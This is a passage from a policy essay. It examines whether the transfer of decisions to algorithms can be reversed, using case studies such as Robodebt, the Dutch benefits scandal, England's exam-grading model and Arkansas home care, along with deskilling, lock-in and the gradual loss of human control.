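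| Dutch benefits | Tax authorities | Parents, Ombudsman, journalists | Court's new reading of the law, then a political scandal | 6 to 8 years | Debt, lost homes and jobs |
| Exam grades | Ofqual and ministers | Pupils and teachers | Protest | 4 days from the results | Lost university places, some only briefly |
| Arkansas home care | State officials | Patients and legal-aid lawyers | Lawsuits and the legislature | Nearly 3 years | About 4,000 people faced cuts |
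| Klarna | Executives | Dissatisfied customers | Executives changed their minds | 15 months | Worse service |

Robodebt's central step was dividing annual income by 26, and the exam model used ordinary statistics. We can therefore learn from these cases what happens when an institution transfers authority, but little about machines that are cleverer than the people supervising them.

### How much people got back

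Ending one system seldom returned its decisions to people. Campaigners against the Arkansas algorithm wrote in Common Dreams (2025) that the legislature told the state to get rid of it. But according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, another account from the campaign, the state replaced it with a simpler system that still used algorithms and found 30 per cent of patients ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal. It took until 2023 for a settlement to require improvements for all of the roughly 11,000 people enrolled, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023).

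In the Netherlands, a second parliamentary inquiry concluded that the patterns behind the scandal were still in place. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the inquiry's report to the House of Representatives, warns that "it could happen again tomorrow". Only the exam model disappeared completely, and pupils sat exams again in 2022.

Repairing the harm takes longer than switching off the program. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), a Dutch government update from March, says that 69,000 people had applied for redress and officials had recognised more than 43,000 as victims. About 19,000 had claimed for further losses, such as a home or a job, and 3,300 of them had been paid. A commission that assesses such losses had 9,000 parents waiting and would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to choose a quicker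 route.

Officials may not know whom they harmed. In June the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* puts the number of falsely accused families at 26,000, while Ramos and Stojmenova Duh put it at about 35,000. A society that reversed a much larger handover would face the same problem in every field at once.

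### What made reversal possible

Victims got results fastest when they knew that others were affected too. Pupils all over England received disappointing grades from Ofqual's model on the same morning, and each could compare her grade with what her teacher had expected. Robodebt's victims received letters one at a time, and many assumed that the mistake was their own. Robodebt's formula was cruder than Ofqual's, but it stayed in use for more than four years.

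Courts helped, but less reliably than the Arkansas case suggests. Dutch judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. In Australia, members of an administrative tribunal rejected debts based on averaging as early as 2017, but the tribunal did not publish such first-instance decisions, so other recipients could not use them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-instance decisions. It also wanted a public body with the power to audit automated decisions.

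Elections mattered mainly afterwards. The government that introduced Robodebt also ended it, and voters did not remove that government until 2022. The new government then set up the royal commission it had promised. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, resigned with his cabinet but won the election two months later. In both countries, politicians had stronger reasons to investigate the failure once it became a scandal than to look for it beforehand.

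In every successful reversal, somebody could still do the work. Teachers in England had already submitted their own grades, so the government could switch to those without any marking. That fallback was imperfect, since the share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about 25 to 38 per cent in a year. Arkansas still had nurses who knew how to assess patients. Klarna could recruit because many people know how to answer customer complaints.

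Staff who handle cases are also likely to notice when something is going wrong, and an agency that has automated its front line has no such staff to warn it. The royal commission recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback and for managers to respond to it.

### Losing the skill

Doctors may lose some skill within months of starting to use AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and in 22.4 per cent after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than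 2,000 colonoscopies.

That would mean 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every thousand, but the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 105. The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, and a rushed doctor could miss more without having lost any skill. Three months is too short to show whether the decline would continue, or how soon practice would reverse it.

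A profession can lose its skill even if no individual does, because people retire. Suppose a bank has 100 loan officers when it automates, stops hiring, and loses 15 per cent of its remaining officers each year. It has 44 left after five years, 20 after ten and 4 after twenty. If each experienced officer can train two new ones in two years, the bank could rebuild its staff of 100 in about two years from 44, four years from 20 and six years from 4. Waiting slows recovery but doesn't prevent it until the last officer leaves. The bank must then find teachers elsewhere, and there may be none if every other bank has automated too.

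Even that loss might not be permanent. People invented lending without teachers, and their successors would have records, textbooks and perhaps machines that would teach them. But they would make expensive mistakes while they learned, and in surgery or air traffic control the mistakes would kill people. A society might reasonably decide not to accept that harm, and its H would then stay low even though recovery was possible.

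### Depending on speed

A machine can also enlarge a task until people can no longer do it. Australian officials used to carry out about 20,000 checks a year on people whose reported income didn't match tax records. At its height, the automated Robodebt system sent out that many notices in a week. The agency would have needed about 52 times as many staff to check that many cases by the old method. Fortunately, it could leave most of them unchecked, because the country could manage without collecting the debts.

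Other institutions can't reduce their work so easily. Suppose a program screens a million card payments a day for fraud. If staff spent two minutes checking each one, the bank would need more than 4,000 people working eight hours a day, and customers would still have to wait at the till. The bank would instead have to approve every payment, refuse every payment or replace the program with simpler rules. Only the last option would keep both the shops and the bank in business, but it would hand the decision to another machine, as Arkansas did.

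### Lock-in

Reversing a handover becomes harder as people build other arrangements around it. Paul Pierson's article *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) illustrates this with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance that the next is red rises to two in three. Early draws can push the mixture towards almost any proportion, but after a hundred draws one more ball changes it by less than a percentage point. Each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more likely, a pattern economists call increasing returns.

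Pierson borrows four causes of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, and all of them could apply to a bank with a lending program. The bank has paid to install the program and would have to pay again to replace it. Its staff have learned to work with the program. Its auditors and suppliers have adapted their systems to the program's output. Students expect the program to stay and don't train for the work it does, as Kulveit and colleagues warned. None of these causes requires the program to be better, a point that *Why do we need social singularity?* also takes from Pierson.

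Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country would gain $2 billion a year from returning some decisions to people. If it discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, that gain is worth $20 billion today. Going back would cost $5 billion, plus $3 billion for each year the country had relied on machines. Reversal is therefore worth the money only in the first five years, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Robodebt took more than four years to stop, so most of such a period could pass before a government even admitted that a system was harmful.

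Pierson thinks politics is more prone to this than markets are, because people in power can change the rules to keep themselves there and politicians seldom plan far beyond the next election. But he doesn't think any arrangement is permanent, since something may eventually weaken whatever sustains it.

In 1886, railways in the American South got rid of a costly arrangement in two days. Most of their lines had rails five feet apart, which kept out trains from the rest of the country. The companies agreed on a date, and workers moved one rail inwards by about three inches along some 11,500 miles of track. The agreement made the change easier because no company had to go first. The southern railways were also joining a standard that their neighbours already used. A country that returned to human judgement while its rivals kept their machines would instead be leaving a shared standard.

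### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose the means to take back control as the economy, the state and culture stop depending on them. The government algorithm cases are some evidence against this. Disabled patients in Arkansas and unemployed Australians paid little tax and could not go on strike, and officials ignored them for years, but they won because they had rights that a judge could enforce.

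But the welfare recipients won with help from lawyers, journalists and judges, from other voters, and from civil servants who obeyed court orders. The state also still needed most of its other citizens, as rich countries that pay pensions do. If machines did all their helpers' work too, welfare recipients would have to seek help from institutions that needed people no more than the agency they were fighting did.

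OGAS supports the same point from the other side, because Garbuzov could not have blocked a machine government that had no ministers to persuade.

### From small reversals to a large one

Robodebt, the exam grades and the Arkansas algorithm all count against the claim that machine authority is irreversible by nature. People who predict permanent disempowerment can accept all three cases and reply that the help came from outside the automated system. Suppose a court, a newspaper, an ombudsman and a legislature each have a 40 per cent chance of exposing a bad program. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 per cent. If all four rely on the same AI to examine the evidence, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance falls towards 40 per cent.

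The programs also failed in ways that people could understand. A woman who had earned nothing in June could prove it, and anyone could see why dividing her yearly income by 26 gave the wrong answer. A very capable machine would produce fewer obvious victims, so people might be slow to notice that they had lost control, or might not mind. It might also make the better decision in most of the cases they contested. Taking back control would then require citizens to accept worse results in order to make the decisions themselves, which none of these governments asked of anyone.

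We can't estimate from these cases how often reversal succeeds, because they are famous for having failed. Researchers don't hold inquiries into systems whose harm nobody has noticed, and they don't usually count the programs that an office quietly abandoned after a month. Leaving out the unnoticed systems makes reversal look too easy, leaving out the abandoned programs makes it look too hard, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

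A large handover might even be easier to reverse in one respect, because it would affect judges, executives and voters as well as people on benefits. If they all disliked it, they would have far more influence than Ethel Jacobs had. But they would have to act before their authority became purely formal, and they might disagree about which decisions to take back first.

A worldwide loss would also require every country to lose its ability to recover. If countries diverge as Jedlička expects, a country that kept its human doctors, judges and loan officers could train people from other countries, much as the four experienced officers could rebuild a bank's staff. Competition might make human judgement too expensive for most decisions there too, but the country would only need to keep enough people in practice to teach others.
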